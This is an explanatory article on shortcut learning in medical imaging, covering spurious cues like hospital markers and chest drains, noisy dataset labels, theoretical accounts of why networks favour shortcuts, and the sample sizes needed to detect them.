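# Shortcut learning in medical imaging and the supervision of AI where correct labels are scarce

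## What a shortcut is, and why medical labels are scarce

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model scores well on test data by relying on something other than what the task should measure. Researchers have found many cases of it in medical imaging, where they train neural networks to recognise disease in X-rays, scans and tissue slides. A neural network is a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Establishing the correct answer for one image can take several specialists, a surgical sample or a year of waiting, so few images come with a fully trustworthy label. People who supervise AI systems in other fields face the same shortage wherever a reliable check takes a lot of time or expert work.

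Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. A network trained to identify the hospital system instead of the disease was right for 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a model that recognises the hospital can make a good guess at the diagnosis without using any information from the lungs.

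### Four cells of a table

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the available data but does not use what the task is meant to measure. It relies on a *spurious cue*, such as the metal token, which is correlated with the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. The *core feature* is the one the model should use, in this case the lung changes of pneumonia.

Suppose that two hospitals pool 1,000 X-rays, and that only the hospital with the sicker patients uses a metal marker. The counts are invented.

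| | Marker present | Marker absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The rule "call it pneumonia if the marker is there" has a *sensitivity* (the share of diseased patients it flags) of 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it clears) is 855 out of 900, or 95%. It classifies 94.5% of all the images correctly without using any medical knowledge.

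Most models produce a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers usually summarise their performance by the *AUC*, which is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, counting ties as half. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1. The diseased patient scores higher in three of the four possible diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The marker rule has an AUC of 0.925.

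*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease, which is 10% in the table. It does not affect AUC, but it does affect the share of alarms that are correct. In the table, 90 of the marker rule's 135 alarms are correct. If prevalence were 1% and the rule had the same sensitivity and specificity, it would raise 585 alarms among 10,000 people, and 90 of them would be correct.

The 55 images in the cells with 10 and 45 are the *conflicting cases*, in which the cue indicates the opposite of the true disease status. They are the only images on which the marker rule and a rule based on the lungs give different answers. If those two cells were empty, the data would have *complete confounding*. Both rules would score 100%, and no measure of accuracy on these data could distinguish them.

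An *internal test* uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an *external test* uses images from elsewhere. On 1,000 new X-rays from the same two hospitals, the marker rule should again have an AUC of about 0.925. At a third hospital, where technicians put a marker on every second patient regardless of illness, its AUC is 0.5. The difference, 0.425, is the *generalization gap*. If the third hospital instead marked 10 of its 100 pneumonia patients and 855 of its 900 others, the rule's AUC would be 0.075, which is worse than guessing. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) includes a similar table for a cue whose correlation with the label reverses at test time. It also lists other names for shortcut learning, among them "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior".

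### Overfitting, and cues that belong to the task

Overfitting is a different failure from shortcut learning. An overfitted model has in effect memorised its training images, including their incidental details, so its score drops on new images from the same source. It might reach an AUC of 0.99 in training and 0.65 on the internal test, whereas the marker rule gets about 0.925 on both because the new images carry the same cue. Zech and colleagues made this distinction about their own results, which all came from images the models had not seen in training.

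Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort decision rules by how widely each one works. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also fit new data from the same source, and fewer still work when the data change systematically. A shortcut is a rule that fits new data from the same source but fails after such a change.

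Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a simple network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have separated the classes by shape, by position or, because the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters broke the link between position and class. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature. The network's design also mattered, as Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

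Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on different data, which is slightly too narrow for medicine. Doctors in every hospital treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a drain in the chest, so a model that detects drains could pass an external test. Zech and colleagues warn that models which exploit common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, the drain-detecting model might miss a collapsed lung in a patient who does not yet have a drain.

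A definition tied to the purpose of the test covers this case. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which audited exam-style questions about medical images, uses such a definition. Under it, no feature is spurious in itself. A chest tube may be what the question asks about, and a patient's age or sex may be clinically necessary. Where the X-ray was taken can also be relevant. Among Mount Sinai patients with portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, against 32.8% in the emergency department, so the location is valid evidence for estimating who is likely to be ill. But a doctor who already knows the location and wants to know what the lungs show would count it twice if the model's answer also relied on it.

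### What a label costs, and how it can be wrong

The cheapest labels come from radiologists' reports that hospitals already hold. Software searches each report for the names of diseases and tries to exclude any that the report says are absent. Researchers labelled three of the large public collections this way: ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from the NIH), CheXpert (224,316 from Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (377,110 from a Boston hospital).

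The labelling software makes crude mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", although the software labelled the image as pneumonia. They asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, 20 per label. The radiologists accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels overall, and between 15% and 45% of the pneumonia labels. The samples are small (15% is three images out of 20), and the radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, so part of the shortfall comes from images that are hard to read rather than from wrong labels.

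It is less clear how much of the fault lies with the software. Rafferty and Rajan found that the original report backed the radiologists against the label for 64 of the 70 disputed CheXpert images, which points to the software. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, blames the reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 images per label in ChestX-ray14 and judged the pneumonia label correct in 50% to 60% of cases, depending on how strict a standard he applied. For emphysema, a lung disease, the figure was 10% to 14%, mostly because the software had confused it with air under the skin, which has a similar name. But the label for an enlarged heart was also right only 52% to 70% of the time, although the dataset's makers had measured 100% when they checked their software against the report text. In their reports, radiologists may write only that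 nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that the referring doctor does not need.

In *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021), radiologists did the labelling instead of software. One labelled 500 studies from the report summaries alone, and five others voted on the images. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged between 0.31 and 0.43. Some of the gap came from the instructions, which told the report reader to leave a general finding blank if a more specific one applied. The rest is harder to remove. Intensive-care reports often don't mention an enlarged heart, and a radiologist who has seen yesterday's film will write that fluid has "decreased" where a colleague with only today's film sees none. Better text software can reduce errors in reading the reports, but it can't fix these differences between the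 reports and the images.

Mined labels can even create a spurious cue. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised the disease as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other hospitals' labels. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals may therefore come from labelling, and a model that reproduced this difference would score better on a test set labelled the same way.

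The next step up is to pay a radiologist to look at the image. This is cheap for an easy question. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers took 2.3 hours on average to label 1,344 X-rays, about six seconds each, and agreed with one another on roughly 95% of them (kappa 0.90). Specific findings are harder to label. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first individually and then in anonymous written discussion. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa.

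| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Panels help, but each one needs three to nine readings per image and still makes errors. A majority vote discards a fracture that only one reader spotted, even though colleagues nearly always accepted such a fracture once somebody pointed it out. Two panels can also agree and be wrong, for example when both miss a nodule that the X-ray shows poorly.

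High raw agreement can also make a panel look more accurate than it is. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, the panel and the expert agreed on 92.9% of 1,652 X-rays, mostly ones without pneumonia, but the panel caught only 232 of the 300 cases that the expert called positive. Because panel labelling is expensive, public collections contain little of it. CheXpert has 224,316 images with mined labels, and 700 studies labelled by panels of three or five radiologists.

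For some diseases, an image alone is not enough to settle the diagnosis. *CheXpert* (2019) lists pneumonia among its labels "despite being a clinical diagnosis", meaning that doctors diagnose it from symptoms and history as well as the X-ray. The *reference standard*, the best available method of establishing the true answer, has to come from something other than a reading of the image.

Biopsy is the usual candidate for a source of correct cancer labels, but it also relies on a person interpreting an image. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, sent tissue images of 792 suspicious skin lesions to eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. They were unanimous on ten of the 73 lesions finally classified as non-invasive melanoma. The panel's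 diagnosis differed from the local hospital's in 14.9% of cases.

The results are similar for breast tissue. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared the diagnoses of 115 practising pathologists with those of a panel of three specialists. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of readings for invasive cancer but on only 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells short of cancer. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, so the overall match of 75.3% probably understates everyday performance. To set the reference diagnoses for 240 biopsies, the three specialists each reviewed every slide independently and held four full-day meetings. They agreed unanimously on 180 of the biopsies before discussing them.

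A biopsy can miss the lesion or give an inconclusive result. Of 766 breast biopsies in *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, 13 contradicted the imaging and another 46 showed lesions of uncertain malignant potential, which call for further steps such as a repeat biopsy or surgery. Doctors also take biopsies mainly from patients with suspected disease, so healthy patients rarely get a label this reliable.

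The remaining way to check a label is to wait and see what happens to the patient. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, a study by British and Irish researchers, used ten disputed breast biopsies from patients whose later surgery found nothing malignant and whose next annual mammogram was normal. Later outcomes depend less on visual judgment than any other check, but they take time and measure something slightly different. Once a surgeon has removed the tissue, nobody can learn what it would have become, and a cancer that appears two years later may not have been there when the image was taken.

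### Small datasets with many images

The number of images in a dataset is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. The Indiana collection that Zech and colleagues used for external testing has 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases of pneumonia. ChestX-ray14 has 227 hernias among its 112,120 images. Many of its images are also near-repeats. Oakden-Rayner counted 13,302 patients with more than one X-ray, and their images make up 84% of the collection. He suspects that many of them are intensive-care patients whose daily X-rays hardly change.

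Conflicting cases are even scarcer. Oakden-Rayner found a chest drain in 80% of the images labeled pneumothorax (collapsed lung), often with no other sign of the condition, presumably because the treatment had worked. Only 60% of the images without a drain were labeled correctly. Of 50 images labeled pneumothorax, about ten would therefore lack a drain, and about six of those would show a collapsed lung. Those six can show whether a model detects collapsed lungs or drains.

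Collecting more of the same kind of data does not help, as Geirhos and colleagues also observe of large datasets in general. Adding 9,000 healthy, unmarked X-rays to the invented table makes the dataset ten times larger and raises the marker rule's specificity from 95% to 99.5%, but there are still only 55 conflicting cases, ten of them with pneumonia. Only those ten patients can show whether a model finds pneumonia without the marker, so each one changes the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

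Even counting the conflicting cases requires a second label for the cue, which nobody will record until someone suspects the cue. ChestX-ray14 has no label for chest drains; Oakden-Rayner noticed them by looking at the images. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues learned this only when they inspected the images by hand, after their network had already distinguished the two departments without error.

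## Theory: why training favours a shortcut when conflicting cases are few

If the lungs on an X-ray show the correct diagnosis only some of the time, a model can raise its score by also using the hospital's metal marker. It is harder to explain why a model would use the marker when the lungs alone would always give the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this question in linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add the results and predict the class from the sign of the total.

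The analysis covers only tasks that should be easy. The core feature always determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The cue has only two values and reaches the classifier as a separate input. Among patients with the same label, the cue is independent of the core feature.

### The four-point example

The smallest such task has two inputs, a core feature and a cue. The core feature is +1 for a diseased patient and −1 for a healthy one. The cue is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label in a fraction p of cases. The inputs have four possible combinations, two where the cue agrees with the label and two where it conflicts.

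Given enough time, the usual training methods bring a linear classifier close to the *maximum-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the core weight is a and the cue weight is b, agreeing cases score a + b and conflicting cases score a − b. Both scores must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are a = 1 and b = 0. The classifier therefore ignores the cue whatever the value of p, even if only one training case in a million conflicts.

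Under complete confounding only the first condition remains, and the smallest solution is a = b = ½. The classifier gives equal weight to both inputs, so their contributions cancel on any conflicting case it is later given. In this example, a single conflicting training case is enough to prevent the shortcut, but classifiers trained on real images do much worse.

### Geometric skew

The four-point example leaves out the variation among real patients with the same disease. When the core feature consists of many numbers that vary from case to case, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the *norm* of the maximum-margin weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew as they added training images of handwritten digits. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they don't prove that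 the norm must grow.

Let w_all be the smallest-norm core weights that fit every training case, and w_min the smallest-norm core weights that fit the conflicting cases. When conflicting cases are few, w_min has a much smaller norm than w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a *geometric skew*.

Suppose the two norms are 10 and 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs weights of norm 10. A classifier that also uses the cue can give it a weight of 1, which brings every agreeing case to the required score. Each conflicting case then starts at −1 and needs another 2 from the core weights, which takes about twice w_min. The total norm is roughly √(1² + 2²), or 2.2, ignoring the effect of those core weights on the agreeing cases. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the smaller norm, so the classifier uses the cue for most patients and in effect memorises the exceptions.

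The ratio r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ controls how far this goes. For a cue with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ cue weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

The cue weight is at least 0.8 at r = 0.01 and at most 0.11 at r = 0.9. At intermediate values, such as r = 0.3, the bounds barely constrain it. When the cue weight is near 1, reversing the cue changes the score by about 2, enough to turn a case that was right by 1 into one that is wrong by 1.

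The digit experiment followed this pattern. Accuracy on images with the reversed cue fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the correlation in training. They also found related failures in neural networks, including one where the visible cue was uncorrelated with the label. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When they tested a network on green images only, its accuracy dropped by 20% or more. They traced the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels. A hospital with an unusual scanner could have the same problem even if its patients were no sicker than those at other hospitals.

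### Statistical skew

The second mechanism operates even in the four-point example, because training always stops after a finite time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. At the first step all cases have about the same error, so each has about the same influence. The cue weight therefore moves in proportion to the share of agreeing cases minus the share of conflicting ones, 2p − 1. In the invented table of 1,000 X-rays, the marker agrees with the label in 945 cases, so this difference is 0.89.

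Later steps correct the mistake, but they get smaller as the classifier fits the data better. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the cue's contribution, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The contribution also grows with the correlation between the cue and the label. Its upper bound contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of cases in which the cue agrees with the label. This factor is 0 when p is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

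They separated this *statistical skew* from the geometric kind by building a training set that contained every image twice, once with an agreeing cue and once with a conflicting one. They then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Exact copies don't change which weights fit the data, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue. The near-identical daily X-rays in medical collections could have the same effect. Ten images of one patient with a chest drain could strengthen a drain shortcut, even though they are evidence from only one patient.

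### Simplicity bias

In those tasks a straight line could separate the classes by the core feature, but in an X-ray a metal token is much easier to detect than pneumonia. Training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme test that Shah and colleagues devised in 2020. They joined pictures of a handwritten 0 to photographs of cars, and pictures of a 1 to photographs of trucks, so that either half gave the label perfectly. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference, even for larger networks or groups of networks. But the 2026 work found that the strongest components of what such networks learn do respond to the vehicle half, so a network can learn a feature that has no visible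 effect on its answers.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn simplicity bias into a calculation. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, measured in bits. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. The first part is a fixed cost and the second grows with the number of cases. A complicated rule becomes worthwhile at the dataset size

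N = (extra bits to describe the core rule) / (bits it saves per label).

In the invented table, someone who knows only whether the marker is present needs about 0.2 bits per image to record the diagnosis. If the lungs determine the diagnosis completely, someone using the lung rule needs no extra bits per image. If the lung rule itself takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the marker rule, it gives the shorter total description above roughly 10,000 images. If the conflicting cases fall from 55 per 1,000 to six, one of them with pneumonia, the marker rule requires only 0.04 extra bits per image, and the lung rule gives the shorter description only above about 50,000 images. With no conflicting cases, the marker rule requires no extra bits either, so it gives the shorter description at any dataset size.

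Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where colour was the cue and shape was the core feature. They also added small watermarks that depended on the source of the image. Across their set-ups, the predicted switching points correlated with the sizes at which trained networks changed features (correlation 0.976). The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares only rules that use entirely separate features.

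More data did not always help. In the watermark experiments, networks relied on digit shape at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermarks at larger ones, because the watermarks were harder to learn but predicted the label better. With enough pooled X-rays, a network could similarly learn to recognise each hospital and apply its disease rate. Training may therefore favour the core feature only when the dataset is neither too small nor too large.

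### The XOR model

Training also affects the order in which a network learns features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the cue to come first. If α is the share of agreeing cases, a network learns the cue faster when

(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the core feature).

The factor 2α − 1 is the same difference that sets the first step in statistical skew. When this factor is 0.89, the cue needs to be only about 12% stronger than the core feature. The proof uses a simplified network whose output changes linearly with its weights. Fazla and Hashemi also trained an ordinary network on bird photographs and saw its response to the background settle much earlier than its response to the bird.

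LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop the linear simplification and follow a small network through its whole training. Each case is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a share λ of cases. The rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a new random batch of cases at every step.

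Training goes through three phases.

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's cue weight takes on the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
2. The cue weight then grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal grow at a similar rate, but the extra push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answers follow the cue.
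3. The last phase takes up most of the training. The network is already confident about agreeing cases, so they contribute less and less to the updates, and the cue weight grows more slowly. The signal hardly grows at all. A unit can learn the signal only from cases close to the threshold at which it switches on, and the large cue weight has moved nearly all cases away from that threshold.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on agreeing cases and to 0 on conflicting ones, where guessing would give one half. Margalit Glasgow had earlier shown that a sample of about d times a power of log d is enough to learn XOR without the cue. With the cue, the network fails at essentially that sample size, and if its initial weights are very small, it fails even with far more data.

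The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so conflicting cases must make up a smaller share of the data as d grows. Their number can still be large. In one simulation with d = 100 and λ = 0.1, every batch of 5,000 contained about 500 conflicting cases, and the signal remained suppressed.

The result changes when λ stays constant and is large enough. In further simulations, the cue weight first rose and then fell, and some units began to learn the signal after about 500 steps. The network ended up with one group of units for the signal and another for the cue, and it never fully unlearned the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully prove this case, but they give a formula for a single idealised unit. If the signal weight starts at 0.01, it takes about five times as long to overtake the cue weight when 1% of cases conflict as when 10% do, and about thirty times as long when 0.1%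 do. Some methods for retraining networks depend on this delay, because the cases a network still gets wrong early in training are mostly conflicting.

This analysis uses new cases at every step, but a hospital with 1,000 labelled X-rays will train on the same images many times. Its network can therefore memorise the few images that conflict with the shortcut, as in geometric skew. It would then classify those images correctly but still fail on new conflicting ones.

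### Batch size and the game-theoretic analysis

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) seems to contradict the XOR theorem. It concludes that full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also trained on random batches, but their network learned the shortcut.

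Li and colleagues model each training image as a player in a game with two strategies. An image follows the core strategy if its influence on the weights mainly strengthens the part of the network that detects the core feature, and the shortcut strategy if it mainly strengthens the part that detects the cue. An image's payoff is the reduction in its own error. In the next round, more images adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random.

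If all images use the same strategy, changing the strategy of one image doesn't raise its payoff, so all-core and all-shortcut populations are both stable. Payoffs can be higher when all images use the core strategy than when all use the shortcut, but in an evenly mixed population the shortcut strategy has the higher payoff. In full-batch training, each payoff depends on the average over all images, and the shortcut strategy takes over in the long run. In mini-batch training, a few images with the core strategy can land in the same batch by chance, where they get higher payoffs than the other images, and the core strategy then spreads to the whole population.

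This argument requires strong assumptions. The network must already contain separate core and shortcut parts, and each image must have exactly one core feature and one shortcut feature. The mini-batch theorem also requires the core strategy to have the higher payoff when all images share a strategy. Li and colleagues say their model matches real mini-batches only approximately. One condition of the full-batch theorem has opposite signs in the statement and the proof, and the derivation works only with the version in the proof.

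The two analyses are compatible because they describe different situations. The XOR theorem needs batches much larger than d, which average out most of the randomness that the game-theoretic result relies on. The XOR theorem also shows that when conflicting cases are very rare, the network doesn't develop the strong core part that Li and colleagues assume. Their assumption fits the simulations with constant λ better, where separate groups of units did form. But the share of conflicting cases doesn't appear in the conditions of either game-theoretic theorem, so these theorems can't give the share below which training favours the shortcut.

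The experimental support is modest. On coloured digits, full-batch training reached 97.10% accuracy and mini-batch training 98.06%, but colour was linked to the label in the same way in the test and training images, so these scores are weak evidence about reliance on colour. More relevantly, Li and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced their measure of shortcut bias, while random noise in the images increased it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a similar benefit from larger training steps. Settings that engineers often choose for speed or convenience can therefore affect which feature a network uses.

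### Underspecification

If such choices change the rule a network learns but barely change its test score, we can't tell from the score which rule it learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models with nearly equal scores on an internal test, as is clearest under complete confounding.

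An epidemic forecast is a simple example. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing, but this growth rate depends on both how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many combinations of the two fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast therefore depends on the fitting procedure's starting values.

In a second example, D'Amour and colleagues used genetic data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to build 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of these stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants in the study's "non-British" group. The rank correlation between performance in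 the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British data gave little assurance that it would also be among the best for the other group.

For neural networks, they retrained the same design on the same data, changing only a small detail such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They then used *stress tests* to check how the resulting models behaved in ways the ordinary test doesn't cover. Models with nearly equal ordinary scores differed on the stress tests in every field they examined: photographs, medical images, language and health records.

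Some medical shortcuts have a different origin. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the photograph, so the ink can improve the best achievable score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure. Developers can use a stress test to find a better model without losing accuracy when a problem is underspecified. In a structural failure, however, a model that ignores the cue will score lower on the internal test, so developers who select models by that score will reject it.

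### How real scans differ from the models

Most of the theory assumes that the core feature determines the label, but chest X-rays often don't settle whether a patient has pneumonia, and many of the labels are wrong. A faint shadow might be ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. With the pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues reported, Bayes' rule then gives a patient with this shadow an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH. The most accurate model for the pooled data therefore has to use the hospital, however many images it learns from.

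Nagarajan and colleagues also assume that, for a given label, the cue is unrelated to the core feature. This assumption does not hold for chest drains, because the core feature is often weakest in the treated patients who have the cue. Real scans also contain many possible cues, while the XOR theorem allows only one. Nagarajan and colleagues note that dropping any of their simplifying assumptions gives a model another way to fail, so the theory probably understates the problem on these points.

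Pretraining may reduce a network's reliance on the shortcut. The XOR network starts from random weights, but developers often start with a network that has already learned from a large and varied set of images. Marty and colleagues suggest that this makes the core rule easier to learn, so a network could switch to it with fewer labelled cases.

None of these results can be converted directly into a specific number of X-rays. The XOR condition compares λ with 1/log d, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, and the number of pixels in an image is not an obvious substitute for d. The 2,000 bits in the compression example was an invented figure. To measure the real one for pneumonia, researchers would need a large set of correctly labelled images in which the marker was unrelated to the disease.

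## Statistics: how many labelled cases it takes to expose a shortcut

The same scarcity that limits training also limits testing. A test can expose a shortcut only through cases where the shortcut and the correct label conflict, so the number of these cases limits what it can detect. The invented table has 55 among its 1,000 X-rays, so a model that follows the marker would score only 5.5 percentage points below one that diagnoses perfectly from the lungs. If only five images conflicted, the difference would be half a point, which is too small to notice in most test sets.

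*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in ChestX-ray14, where a network had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its misses noticed that many of these patients had no chest drain, and then recorded the drains in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Most of the positive cases had a drain, so the untreated patients, who are in the most danger, had little effect on the overall AUC.

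### Ten cases and no misses

Suppose that a test set contains ten patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and that the model finds all ten. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the model misses a share π of such patients, its chance of finding all n of them is (1 − π)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

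For n = 10, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 0.259. The perfect result is compatible with a model that misses 26% of drain-free patients. One miss among the ten would raise the bound to 39%. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small drug-safety studies and repeat an older warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

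Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − π) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When π is small, ln(1 − π) is close to −π, so π is close to 3/n. This simpler version is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

| Cases, none missed | Exact upper bound on miss rate | 3/n |
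|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Six is about the number of genuine drain-free cases among 50 ChestX-ray14 images labelled as pneumothorax.

Some common methods understate this uncertainty. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook (Wald) interval for a proportion p observed in n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For ten successes out of ten, it gives 100% ± 0. Wilson's method, which is more accurate near 0% and 100%, gives 72% to 100%.

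André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared methods for computing confidence intervals by drawing thousands of artificial test sets from distributions fitted to real models' outputs. With ten cases, Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test cases, contained it 91% of the time. At that size the typical interval was about 0.5 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 took around 250 cases for classification tasks. With 50 cases, the bootstrap's severe failures for accuracy all occurred on datasets with unbalanced classes, and most disease datasets are unbalanced.

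### Telling 90% from 70%

To show that a model relies on drains, researchers need to compare its sensitivity in patients with and without them. Suppose the true values are 90% and 70%. A typical design accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (a two-sided 5% test) and an 80% chance of detecting the real one (80% *power*). The number of cases needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

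where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and p̄ is their average, here 0.8. The first term is 1.96 × √0.32 = 1.109 and the second is 0.84 × √0.30 = 0.460. Their sum squared is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 61.5, or 62 cases per group. Smaller gaps cost much more: telling 90% from 80% takes 199 per group.

The number of images researchers must label to find those 62 drain-free cases depends on how they look for them. If 1% of patients have a collapsed lung and a quarter of those lack a drain, one image in 400 is a drain-free case. Random sampling then needs 62 × 400 = 24,800 labelled images on average, and roughly 29,000 for a 90% chance of finding at least 62. The sample would also contain about three times as many collapsed-lung patients with drains as without, so a test designed for unequal groups could use fewer images, but still more than 15,000.

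If researchers already know which patients have a collapsed lung, they can pick 62 with a drain and 62 without. If three experts read each image, this takes 372 readings instead of 74,400.

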